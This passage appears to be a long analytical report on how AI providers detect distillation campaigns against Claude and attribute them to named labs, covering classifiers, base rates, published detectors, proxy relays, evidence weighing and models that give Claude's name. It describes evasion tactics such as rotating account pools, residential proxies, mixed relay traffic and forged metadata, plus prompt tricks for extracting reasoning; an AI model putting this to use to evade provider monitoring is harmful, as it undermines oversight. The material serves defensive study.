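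Anthropic also has classifiers for attempts to elicit reasoning. Some of the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A maths teacher who wants a worked solution asks for something similar. The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers requests for reasoning, critiques of reasoning, automatic grading and synthetic data, and acknowledges that each of these methods also has benign uses.

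### One prompt, 3,500 accounts

The clearest published case is the campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-16005 and attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Software added the same prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. At the peak, according to Anthropic, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

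Anthropic's account does not explain how it grouped the traffic. In a companion study, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar takes the shared prompt to be what linked the accounts. If so, the link is much stronger than in the data-analyst example. Thousands of strangers may independently describe a role in similar words, but they are unlikely to write the same instruction about tags. The tags also suggest automation, because they let a program extract and store the reasoning from each answer.

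A common prompt could still have an innocent source, such as a popular tool that attaches it to every request. It could also come from a proxy operator who adds it to customers' requests to collect reasoning for sale, in which case the traffic would be a single operation run by the operator rather than a lab. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. This is evidence against a popular tool, because its unrelated users would have returned at different times or not at all. It doesn't rule out a proxy operator, who could have moved all the customers at once.

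### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly honest accounts if campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to a campaign. A classifier catches 95% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The provider then checks each flagged account for a second sign, such as a payment card shared by many accounts. This sign appears in 60% of campaign accounts and 0.1% of honest ones.

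| Stage | Campaign accounts | Honest accounts | Share of accounts that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flagged, and with a shared card | 570 | 10 | 98% |

Odds give the same result. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to the campaign are 1 to 999. The classifier multiplies them by 95, which is 95% divided by 1%, and the card check multiplies them by 600, giving about 57 to 1. But the card check misses 380 of the 950 campaign accounts that the classifier caught.

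This multiplication assumes that the two signs are independent among honest accounts, which may not be true. A firm that runs large automated jobs from several accounts is more likely than most customers to trip the classifier, and it probably pays for all the accounts with one corporate card. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged accounts share a card, 999 honest accounts remain alongside the 570 correctly flagged ones, and only 36% of the accusations are right. Signs of different kinds are stronger evidence than several versions of the same sign, but how much stronger depends on how often honest customers show them together.

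Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its safeguards below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. The implications of that rate depend on whether it refers to accounts or requests. If it refers to accounts, a rate of exactly 0.1% in the example would flag 999 honest accounts along with the 950 guilty ones, so about half of the flags would be right before any further check. If it refers to requests, a company that sends 10,000 a month could have up to ten blocked by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks.

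Such a rate is also hard to measure, because somebody must know which accounts were honest. Anthropic's other headline figure has a similar weakness. It estimated from early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The amounts before and after the cut would both omit any harvesting that its systems never recognised as distillation.

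### What published detectors achieve

Academic detectors have error rates that outsiders can check. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared windows of 1,500 queries with earlier, normal traffic. A language model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. The test then computes

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

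where x and x′ are queries from normal traffic, y and y′ are queries from the new window, and k is a similarity score that is high for queries that lie close together. If both sets come from the same mixture of subjects, the terms roughly cancel. If the new window leans towards something else, the result is positive. Nobody has to show the detector an attack first, since comparisons between batches of normal traffic set the threshold for an alarm.

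The table gives the share of windows that set off an alarm. Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA, an older method designed to watch one account at a time, for the same test.

| Attack queries in the window | MMD | PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The attack queries came from earlier extraction research and included medical questions and Wikipedia-style passages, so they may be easier or harder to spot than attack queries in 2026. Real customers also change their habits. When Khilar ran an MMD test on whole weeks of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the test raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks without a campaign, although its threshold was set for 1%.

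Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose questions shift in the same direction. The final test used 17 weeks that had played no part in their design, and simple campaigns of 50 accounts sending questions from a public maths dataset. The detectors caught these campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, methods that examine each account separately caught almost nothing. When one of the new detectors raised an alarm, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider that counted only the flagged accounts would greatly underestimate the campaign's size.

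These results come from small populations in which the campaign held at least 14% of the accounts. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive when the share was 2.5% or less. In the base-rate example above, the campaign's share is 0.1%.

According to Khilar, similarities among honest users limit how well a company can detect a campaign. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a deadline, and company scripts send the same template from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group of that week. Khilar states that if an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign in a fraction π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. If α is 1% and π is 20%, that limit is 5%.

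Detectors do better when an investigator already has some of the accounts. Khilar's query method recovered 96 to 100% of a campaign's accounts when given 30% of them, though the campaign's size was known and the thresholds were tuned to the test. Khilar's timing study started from a fifth of the accounts and ranked the others by how well their activity fitted that of the known ones. For several common kinds of load-balancing software, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one at least 92% of the time within 20 minutes. For some other kinds, the method was no better than chance. A search of the Chutes logs with no known accounts missed nearly all the rotating groups that Khilar had planted. A provider would therefore do best to find the first accounts through a prompt or a payment record, then use timing to find the rest.

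### Honest customers who look like distillers

A start-up that writes booking software for dentists might need 50,000 invented phone calls to test it. Its requests follow one template, concern one subject and arrive from a script at regular intervals. But it has a single account in its own name, pays with its own card and has no reason to spread the work across accounts. The provider sees one heavy customer and can ask what the invented phone calls are for. The log would look the same if the start-up used them to train a model that competes with the provider's.

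Benchmark companies are harder to tell apart from distillers. Khilar simulated honest groups that put a standard set of school maths questions to a model from three or ten accounts. They set off the query detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as actual distillation did. The Chutes logs contained a probable example of benchmarking, in which 16 accounts each made exactly 273 requests in one hour, every account to a different model. A sudden move to a new model, like the one Anthropic reported of MiniMax, is not conclusive either, because a benchmark company might also redirect all its traffic on the day of a release. Later traffic is a better test, since a benchmark run ends when the questions run out, while a lab collecting training data needs new tasks all the time.

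Five doctoral students who study how models reason might each open an account, pay from one grant, run the same script overnight and ask for every step. They would show nearly all the signs of coordination at once, and a detector that flagged them as coordinated would be right. They differ from a campaign mostly in their scale and in using their own names. Students in Shanghai who buy access through a transfer station don't use their own names, so the provider would have to judge them by volume, or by what they did with the answers, which it cannot see.

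A routing service sends requests from thousands of unrelated users through one customer's credentials. It can look like a coordinated campaign because it runs day and night, has one payer and moves as much text as a large enterprise. Its prompts vary as much as its users do, which is the best evidence that no single project is behind them. But a popular coding assistant attaches the same long instructions to every request, which can make thousands of programmers appear to use one fixed prompt. An analyst has to remove that text before comparing the rest.

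Khilar's query study also tested having the provider slow a suspicious group of accounts at random times and watch whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulation, this detected every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time.

### Ordinary customers in the same accounts

One account may serve many customers. In its September report, Anthropic described an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The reseller logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

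Suppose a proxy network sends 1,000,000 requests a day through 2,000 accounts, and 100,000 of those requests come from one lab. If the operator spreads the lab's requests evenly, each account sends 500 requests a day, of which 450 come from ordinary users and only 50, or 10%, are distillation. Liu and colleagues' test still caught most windows of traffic at that share, but it missed about four in ten when the share was 5%.

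The same mixture can make the campaign look larger than it is. If a provider finds the lab's prompt in all 2,000 accounts and counts everything they sent, it will report 1,000,000 requests a day, ten times the true number. It will also report 2,000 accounts, although the lab rented only a share of each. Counting only the requests that carry the prompt avoids the overcount but misses any the lab sent without it.

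Published totals may depend heavily on how a company decides which exchanges to count. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through Zhipu's program for cleaning extracted reasoning, and attributed more than 3 million to the company as a whole. In GTG-16005, counting by account would attribute to Alibaba the DeepSeek and Xiaomi requests that shared its accounts, while counting by fixed prompt probably would not. Anthropic does not state which method it used for the campaign's total of 151 million exchanges.

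Relays are the extreme case of mixed traffic, because nearly every request comes from an ordinary customer. The requests that Anthropic says Moonshot AI forwarded to Claude came to fewer than six per account per day. A volume limit low enough to catch those accounts would catch almost everybody. The text of the requests offers little help either, since Kimi's customers wrote them for their own purposes. Khilar concludes that if relayed questions have the same mixture as those of Claude's own customers, no monitor that sees only the questions can tell them apart. To find a relay, a provider needs other evidence, such as network addresses, client software and payment records.

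## How a campaign is tied to a named organisation

A company that has grouped 3,000 accounts into one campaign still does not know who ran it. The names on the accounts may be false, the payment cards may belong to strangers, and the network addresses may lead only to a proxy. To accuse a lab, and then its managers or its government, the company has to go through four steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

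| Step | What the accuser has to show | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account to person | A particular person sent the requests | The account carries a false or borrowed identity |
| Person to employer | The person worked for the lab and sent the requests as part of the job | The person had left the lab, or was using Claude privately |
| Employer to management | Managers ordered the campaign or knew of it | A team acted without approval |
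| Management to state | Officials directed the campaign or knew of it | Officials knew only what the press had reported about distillation |

Claim 3, that people working for the lab ran the campaign, covers the link between an account and its user's employer. Claims 4 and 7 cover management and the state.

Investigators of computer break-ins have dealt with attribution for decades. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and notes that the kind that matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. For example, a provider that only wants to stop the traffic can ban the accounts without knowing whose they are.

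*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. Investigators may be able to establish from log files how an intruder got in, but they can seldom tell why, and more technical detail does not make the political conclusion any firmer. For example, a provider could read every prompt in 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, and still not know who approved the campaign's budget.

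Rid and Buchanan also explain why investigators trying to identify an organisation look for individuals. A bombed country can often recognise the attacking air force from the aircraft's type and flight path, without knowing the pilots' names. Network traffic has no markings, so a named person is often the best link to an organisation.

The main example is an investigation that the security company CrowdStrike published in 2014. Nathaniel Hartley, one of its researchers, found somebody using the handle "cpyy" in a series of break-ins, and registration records connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs online, some in a folder called "office", and details in them matched the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Because the employer was an army unit, identifying it also identified the state. The accused AI labs are companies, so the same chain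 of evidence would identify the employer but not connect it to a government.

The last step raises a legal question as well as a factual one. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, publishes countries' views on how international law applies online. Under Canada's statement, a state is responsible for a private actor that acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, and knowledge alone is not enough. The American agencies alleged only that the government was probably aware of the campaigns, which would not meet this test even if proven.

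### Methods from hacking investigations

The US intelligence community set out its approach in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which draws on the guide, investigators examine an attacker's techniques, malicious software, infrastructure and likely intent, along with information from outside sources. They test competing theories before naming anyone.

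Some of this applies poorly to distillation. A distiller does not break into the provider's computers, so there is no malicious software to study, and such software often helps identify hackers. Researchers concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared parts that were not in general circulation. The nearest equivalent in a distillation campaign is the program that sends the requests, but many resellers run the same free relay software.

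In the September report's chapter on hacking, Anthropic writes that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI lets one person do what used to take a skilled team. A complicated pipeline for extracting reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of a large lab than it would have been two years ago.

Companies also have fewer sources than governments. Rid and Buchanan use the term "aperture" for the range of sources an investigator can draw on. In the late 1990s, intruders copied data from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. A military task force started with computer evidence from the police, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspected buildings, which it checked for recently installed communications equipment. Together, these sources let it attribute the intrusions to the Russian government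 with reasonable certainty. Anthropic has its own logs, public information and whatever its partners share. It can't intercept a manager's phone calls, the kind of evidence that would settle the upper steps.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In February, Anthropic said it based its attributions on network-address correlation, request metadata, "infrastructure indicators" and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It also mentioned payment methods and timing in its accounts of particular labs.

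Network-address correlation compares the places that requests come from. Most addresses in a proxy network reveal nothing about the customer. The first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case used residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home connections. But operators make mistakes. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on his anonymising software before logging in to a chat system, which gave the FBI his real network address. Similarly, an account that usually connects through homes in Ohio might connect once from an office in Hangzhou.

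Such a slip identifies the owner of a connection, who may not be the user. Everybody in an office building or on a university campus may share one address. The problem is worse with Alibaba, which is also one of Asia's largest cloud companies and rents servers to many other firms. A request from an address registered to Alibaba could come from any of those firms.

The strongest clues Anthropic has described come from request metadata. In February the company wrote that metadata had let it trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not say which details matched. If, for example, a request carried an unusual username from the settings of a programmer's laptop, and a public code-sharing page under the same username listed Moonshot as the employer, this would link the account to a person and the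 person to the lab.

The value of such a match depends on how rare the detail is. A match on a work email address would be much stronger evidence than a match on the name Zhang Wei, which about 300,000 people in China share. Profiles go out of date when people change jobs, and a careful sender can remove or alter much of the metadata because their own software fills it in.

A shared payment method links accounts to one another, but it links them to a lab only if the card or bank account belongs to the lab or its staff. In the Alibaba case, the operators of the first pool paid with virtual cards, whose numbers an issuer creates on demand. In a proxy network, the reseller normally pays rather than the lab.

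"Infrastructure indicators" probably means the servers, domains and relay programs that the requests pass through, though Anthropic does not define the phrase. Hackers often reuse servers, which helps investigators connect their operations. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators' next questions depend on whether the operator owns, rents or has hijacked a server. A rented server may lead to a hosting company that knows its customer, while a hijacked one leads to another victim. They also cite the security company FireEye's work on "digital quartermasters", suppliers that equip several hacking groups with the same software. Investigators who did not know about the supplier could mistake those groups for one. A transfer station may lead investigators to confuse labs in the same way.

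Anthropic attributed a campaign to MiniMax partly by comparing the dates of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. Suppose a lab releases a model every 90 days. An unrelated campaign has a 14 in 90 chance, about 16%, of ending in the two weeks before a release. If the lab's own campaigns always ended in that window, a match would multiply the odds that the lab was responsible by about six. This is a useful check on a lab that analysts already suspect, but a poor way to pick a suspect. If six labs release models on that schedule, independently of one another, there is a 64% chance that a campaign unrelated to any of them would match at least one.

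Anthropic detected the MiniMax traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Anthropic's analysts had already attributed the traffic to MiniMax, the release tested that attribution, because it could have proved them wrong. Anthropic's account does not give the date of the attribution.

The hours when a campaign is active are less useful for identifying a lab than in spying cases. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the hackers' servers were active during Shanghai office hours and went quiet at lunchtime. All of China uses one time zone, so such a pattern cannot distinguish between DeepSeek, Alibaba and a reseller in Shenzhen.

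Anthropic wrote that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. If another provider identified the same organisation from its own metadata, that would strongly support the attribution. But Anthropic also sends technical indicators to other labs and cloud companies. A partner that finds an address supplied by Anthropic in its logs has learned that the same operators use both services, but not who they are.

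The text of the requests may also identify a lab, although Anthropic did not list it among its grounds for attribution. People who ask Claude to repair a company's software show it that company's code, often with the names of projects and servers. The September report includes details that are hard to explain otherwise. Anthropic writes, for example, that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu employees moved from its Fable model to an older one "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Somebody may have typed that reason into a prompt. Code is good evidence of who a user works for, but contractors and former employees may have the same files.

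### The MiniMax shell company

In September, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax had built its own proxy service through a shell company. The company has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose its parent. It sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not to any Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges with those models for training.

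This evidence concerns the purpose of the service, and it is weak even for that. An independent reseller would have good reason to sell only American models, because customers in China can buy Chinese ones directly and cheaply. Omitting MiniMax's models would be a little odd if MiniMax owned the company openly, but a hidden owner might want to leave them out.

None of it shows that MiniMax owns the company. Evidence of ownership would be an entry in a company register, a shared director, a bank transfer, or MiniMax staff running the service's computers. Anthropic may have some of this evidence, since it could hardly have connected the two companies from the product list alone, but it has not published any.

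### The evidence published for each lab

The table lists what Anthropic has published to link each campaign to the lab it named. It leaves out signs that only link accounts to one another, such as DeepSeek's synchronised traffic, and descriptions of what a lab did with the answers.

| Lab | Accusation | Published evidence of identity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
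| Moonshot AI | February | Request metadata matched to the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | February | Unspecified metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing that fitted the product roadmap |
| Alibaba | September | None |
| Moonshot AI | September | None |
| DeepSeek | September | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | None, apart from a reference to the conduct of employees |
| Xiaomi | September | Most of the requests began as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending |
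| SenseTime | September | None |
| MiniMax | September | The shell company's choice of models |

Anthropic does not say which of the three February attributions were supported by network addresses or partners' reports. The Xiaomi entry is stronger than it looks because Anthropic says the requests replayed conversations that users had held with Xiaomi's own models. Few parties besides Xiaomi would have a large store of those conversations, though the routing services that carried many of them might.

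The largest accusation has some of the weakest published evidence. In September, Anthropic attributed nearly ten times as many exchanges to Alibaba as it had to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined in February, but it has not explained how it knows that Alibaba was responsible. The February findings make the September findings about those three labs easier to believe, since a lab that has run one campaign is a more likely suspect in a later one. Anthropic's February post did not include Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi or SenseTime.

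In the same September report, Anthropic gives more checkable detail about other kinds of case. For a network of deceptive dating apps, it lists domain names, a network address and the names of the apps. For a hacking group that it links to Russian espionage, it gives one operator's language and online handle and describes the group's targets. It publishes nothing comparable for the seven labs, perhaps with good reason, since a lab that learns which detail exposed its staff will remove it. Rid and Buchanan accept that publication can harm an investigator's sources, but argue that more detail makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders improve on it.

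### A reseller with several labs as customers

Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case, apparently those in the second pool, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Anthropic.

This finding limits what evidence about an account can prove. If three labs send requests through the same account, its registration details, payment card and login address may identify the reseller, but they cannot show whether Alibaba or DeepSeek sent a given request. Only something sent with the request itself can show that, such as a fixed prompt, a stray username or a piece of internal code.

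The finding also helps Anthropic's case to some extent. Its analysts identified three labs in one pool of accounts, so they presumably had some way to sort the requests and did not attribute the whole pool to its largest customer. Anthropic does not describe the method or say what proportion of requests it could sort. If, for example, it could assign 60% of a pool's traffic to Alibaba and 10% to the other two labs, the remaining 30% might belong to any of them or to unrelated customers.

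A reseller could also have run the campaign itself to collect reasoning for sale. To rule this out, Anthropic would need evidence that Alibaba's staff chose the prompts or ran the program that sent them. Anthropic states that Alibaba's pipeline injected the prompt, but does not explain how it knows the pipeline was Alibaba's.

The allegation that Moonshot AI answered its customers with Claude has a similar alternative explanation. Moonshot publishes the weights of many Kimi models, so other companies can sell access to Kimi, and one of them could have swapped in Claude. But Claude costs more to use than Kimi, so a reseller paying for Claude would lose money on every request. The swap would make sense for a reseller that had stolen access or wanted the answers as training data.

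### Contractors and lone employees

AI labs buy much of their training data from outside suppliers. Suppose a lab orders 100,000 worked coding problems from a small firm in Chengdu, and the firm gets them from Claude without telling the lab. The prompts would suit the lab's needs and the traffic would end before its next release, which would implicate the lab, but the metadata would lead to the firm's staff. If Anthropic matched metadata to senior people at Moonshot, a contractor probably wasn't responsible in that case. In the Alibaba case, the phrase "operators affiliated with Alibaba" could include a contractor.

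The size of a campaign is a fair indication of whether an employee acted alone. At one US cent per exchange, which is probably less than a long answer from Claude costs, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $1.5 million. No engineer would pay that personally, so somebody with a budget at Alibaba or a supplier must have known. At the same rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost $1,500, which a few researchers could have spent on a side project without asking anyone. The published evidence therefore links the February campaign to DeepSeek as the researchers' employer, but does little to show that the company approved it.

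### Planted clues

A false flag is an operation disguised as someone else's work. The standard example in computing is Olympic Destroyer, malicious software that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018. Microsoft's programming tools store in each program a little-known record of the tool versions used to build it. In Olympic Destroyer, this record exactly matched one in software used by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the record listed older tools than the ones used to build the program. Somebody had copied it from the Lazarus software. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

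The exact match made the North Korean theory look strong because such a match hardly ever happens by chance, but the attackers had forged it. A clue that is very unlikely to be a coincidence may still be easy to forge, so investigators have to consider coincidence and forgery separately. Rid and Buchanan warn that hackers can easily fake working hours, and that a sophisticated attacker can also fake the language settings in software. Usernames and client details in a request are no harder to fake.

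A lab that copies Claude's answers has little reason to frame a competitor, since it hopes nobody will notice the traffic. Accidental misattribution is more likely. Sellers of bulk accounts need believable identities and could easily take them from the public profiles of well-known engineers, so a provider might find the names of senior AI researchers on accounts those people never used. Analysts can check for this, because a seller who copied profiles at random would use staff from many companies, whereas Anthropic reports a match with one. Details that the user's computer generates would also be better evidence than anything typed into a registration form.

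According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, some attackers who plant false clues do not necessarily expect to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. They want to make the public doubt attribution, so that governments find it harder to respond. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr writes that linking an attack to a person, and especially to a state, raises legal and political issues as well as technical ones. An accused lab can benefit from the mere possibility of forgery, and the less evidence the accuser has published, the harder it is to rebut that suggestion.

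### Combining clues

Analysts usually have several imperfect clues, which they can combine using the odds method applied earlier to flagged accounts. Each clue is weighted by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the clue if the suspect is responsible divided by the chance of seeing it if somebody else is. The numbers in this example are invented.

Ten labs could have run a campaign, and at first each is equally likely to be responsible. The odds that it was Lab X are therefore 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Analysts then find three clues.

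- An address that Lab X's office uses appears in the traffic. This would happen in 50% of cases if X were responsible and in 10% if it were not, so the weight is 5.
- A username in the metadata matches a researcher at X. The figures are 50% and 1%, so the weight is 50.
- The traffic ends shortly before X releases a model. The figures are 60% and 20%, so the weight is 3.

If the clues are independent, their combined weight is 5 × 50 × 3 = 750. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 750:9, a probability of 98.8%.

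Now suppose the analysts had no separate record of X's office addresses and linked the address to X only because the researcher's account had used it. The address then adds nothing to the username as evidence, because they would have labelled it as X's whether or not the researcher was really behind the account. Its weight is 1, and the odds are only 150 to 9.

| After adding | Probability if the address is independent | Probability if the address repeats the username |
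|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Address | 35.7% | 10% |
| Username | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| Timing | 98.8% | 94.3% |

The fall from 98.8% to 94.3% raises the chance of accusing the wrong lab nearly fivefold, from 1.2% to 5.7%. The error grows each time the same evidence is counted again. If analysts gave a weight of 5 to each of ten records from the same username, they would multiply the odds by almost ten million, even though the repeated records added no new information.

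The correct rule is to give each clue the weight it still has once the earlier clues are known. In symbols, for two clues A and B and a hypothesis H, the combined weight is

P(B | H) / P(B | not H) × P(A | B, H) / P(A | B, not H)

The second fraction is 5 when the address is independent of the username and 1 when the address adds no new evidence. Many real clues fall between these values. If the address still had a weight of 2 after accounting for the username, the final figure would be 97.1%.

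The same mistake can occur between organisations, because a government may receive one finding by several routes when several companies report the same set of accounts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, produced a scheme for describing cyber threats. Its *Cyber Threat Framework* planned processes to reduce or eliminate the double-counting of threat data. An accuser who lists addresses, metadata and infrastructure as separate grounds should likewise explain whether the analysts found each one separately, which Anthropic has not done.

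The possibility of forgery limits how much one clue can count. Suppose there is a 2% chance that, if X is innocent, somebody has planted the username. The chance of seeing it by coincidence or forgery is then about 3% instead of 1%, and its weight falls from 50 to about 17. With the other clues at their full weights, the probability that X is responsible is 96.5%. Even if a coincidence were impossible, the username's weight could not exceed 25 (50% divided by 2%). To get past that limit, the analysts would need a different kind of clue, preferably one that the same forger could not have planted.

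Nobody has published real weights for these clues. To estimate them, a provider would need a set of past campaigns where it knew for certain who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan are also wary of formal methods in this field because they think abstraction can hide a lack of insight. The calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for putting a percentage on a real accusation.

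### What "high confidence" means

Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign to a specific lab "with high confidence", and it used the same phrase in September. It did not define the phrase in either account.

American intelligence agencies distinguish likelihood, the probability that something is true, from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets the rules for intelligence reports, divides likelihood into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst following the rules might write that Lab X's staff very likely ran a campaign, meaning 80 to 95%, and then state in a separate sentence moderate confidence in that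 judgement, because all the evidence came from one company's logs.

Even intelligence agencies have disagreed about what confidence levels mean. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that the agencies' rules did not define the levels. Most organisations used high, moderate and low but applied different criteria. All gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. The paper notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, also stated confidence levels without explaining them.

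The 2018 guide to attribution defines confidence levels more clearly. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, high confidence means that investigators have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. If Anthropic uses "high confidence" in this sense, its analysts have ruled out the reseller, the contractor and the planted clue as explanations in all seven September cases. Outsiders cannot rule them out in any of the cases from the published evidence.

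Commercial investigators use similar scales. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, from the security company Sophos, reserves high confidence for judgements that generally rest on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple public and private sources, with few gaps. Partners' reports might meet that requirement in some of the February cases. Anthropic's September report does not cite partners' reports in support of any attribution to a lab.

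Investigators can also favour the answer they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists carried out a cyber attack and assume that Iran ordered it, because this fits what they already believe. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and argued in the February post that the attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls", a policy it already supported. Its analysts may still be right. But Rid and Buchanan suggest having a separate team repeat or check the whole analysis when the stakes are high enough, and Anthropic does not mention such a review in either account.

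The Congressional Research Service also ranks accusations by who makes them. Court findings, indictments and official statements come highest, followed by research from security companies, which usually includes evidence. Victims' own accusations come last, as "conjecture", because they rarely include evidence. Anthropic is both victim and researcher. Its February accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are closer to a security company's research, since they explain the kind of evidence that led it to the labs' staff. Its September claim that SenseTime was behind the campaign is, as published, closer to a victim's accusation.

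## What the suspected model can show about its training

The provider's logs cannot settle claim 5, that lab X used the answers to train model M, but M itself may carry traces of its training. Anyone can query M, and if the lab has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can inspect those too. In these cases, this is the only kind of evidence a sceptic can gather without the accuser's logs.

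### Models that give another model's name

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that a screenshot of the model introducing itself as Claude, made by Anthropic, spread almost immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then measured how often this happened.

Greenblatt asked K3 about its identity in several phrasings and used models from Qwen and OpenAI as controls. Neither control called itself Claude in 48 attempts, according to a summary of the results in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, by Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim. K3 did so in 7 of 48, or about 15%, according to people who debated the analysis online. If K3 and Qwen were equally prone to the mistake, all seven cases would come from K3 by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but the 15%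 depends heavily on the questions, because most of the Claude answers came from a single phrasing. Without it, the rate would have been much lower.

On 17 July, Berczi and Kim asked K3 directly who it was ten times, with no operator instructions, and it answered "Claude" four times. With so few attempts, the true rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 69%. On 20 July K3 gave its own name all ten times, and it did not claim to be Claude in any of the 40 answers they collected that day. They suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. Moonshot has since published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes, so anyone can now repeat the question on a copy that Moonshot cannot alter.

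Greenblatt also tried prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. K3 produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", the dated name programs use to request a specific Claude version through the API. Real Claude models never call themselves by such names. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that without an operator's instructions, the newest models can identify their model family but not their version.

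K3 is therefore unlikely to have learned the identifier from Claude's answers alone. API logs record which model wrote each reply, so a lab that trained on whole log entries could have taught its model the identifier by accident. But the identifier also appears in public code, because any program that asks for that version has to include it. It is dated November 2025, and K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Kimi K3*), so K3 could have learned it from a code-sharing site.

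The main innocent explanation for a model giving another model's name as its own is web text in its training data. Since late 2022 people have posted enormous numbers of chatbot conversations online, and a model trained on them learns that an assistant often answers "ChatGPT" or "Claude" when asked its name. Developers then train the model to give its own name, with varying success. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of 102 models, found that more than a third gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3 did so in 16% of its answers and Kimi K2.5 in 39%.

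A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models short questions in eight languages. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. One screenshot of a model giving a wrong name therefore provides almost no evidence, but a rate of 15% or 40% is unusual and needs an explanation.

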